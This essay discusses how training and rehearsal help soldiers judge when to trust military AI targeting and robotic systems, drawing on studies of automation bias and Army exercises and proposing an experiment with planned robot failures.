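In 2020 Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, asked about its new AI targeting tools, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) try to answer him in *Trusting AI*, after observing the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises for two years. They recommend that nearly everyone in the military learn something about AI and data, and that the Army train and certify the people who use these systems. They also recommend that commanders and operators watch a system work in conditions like those they will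 fight in before deciding how much to leave to it.

In one of their examples, a classifier trained on tanks in the desert will probably make mistakes with a tank partly covered in snow. An explanation on the screen might highlight the shape of the turret, but the operator would learn nothing from that about the snow. If her instructors have shown her the system failing in winter, she will be suspicious before the picture appears, so doubting the system will take no extra time.

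Training can also teach soldiers to do the task themselves. The drone operator can compare an agent's label with her own judgement only if she knows what a launcher looks like, and no explanation can teach her that in 20 seconds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining training with better design and procedures. Design still matters because even the best-trained operator can't check evidence that isn't on her screen.

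Some of the preparation for working with AI has to happen just before a mission. After a week of tests with Marines and robotic vehicles in California, the DARPA manager Phil Root said that using AI "starts in mission planning and rehearsal", according to C4ISRNET's *Knock, knock. Who's there?* (2019). In a rehearsal, soldiers can see what the robot does at a blocked road and agree on who will take over.

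Learning how often an agent errs takes more practice than most schedules allow. If an agent errs one time in ten, a soldier will typically see two errors in 20 practice cases, which is consistent with any true error rate from about 1 to 32 per cent. After 100 cases with ten errors, the range is still about 5 to 18 per cent. If only a few of those cases were trucks at dusk, she will know very little about how often the agent errs on them.

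Instructors can speed this up by choosing cases in which the agent fails, but soldiers may come to think it fails constantly and reject good advice in the field, so instructors should also tell them how often it fails in ordinary use. Pfaff's objection limits all of this to tasks with checkable answers. A staff officer can practise on 100 images of trucks and learn which labels were wrong, but she can't learn which plans were wrong for a war that hasn't happened.

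Training can also lead soldiers to trust a system too much. The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust their system, and they did. At Fort Carson, substantial training did not persuade the crews to use technology that kept going wrong, and perhaps they were right not to use it.

The Army could test what training adds by having platoons spend a week with the same robot, randomly assigning some to ordinary drills and others to drills with planned failures and a review of each failure. Half of each group could have a display that explains the robot's actions. A mock battle at the end would show which soldiers took over when the robot was about to fail and left it alone when it wasn't.
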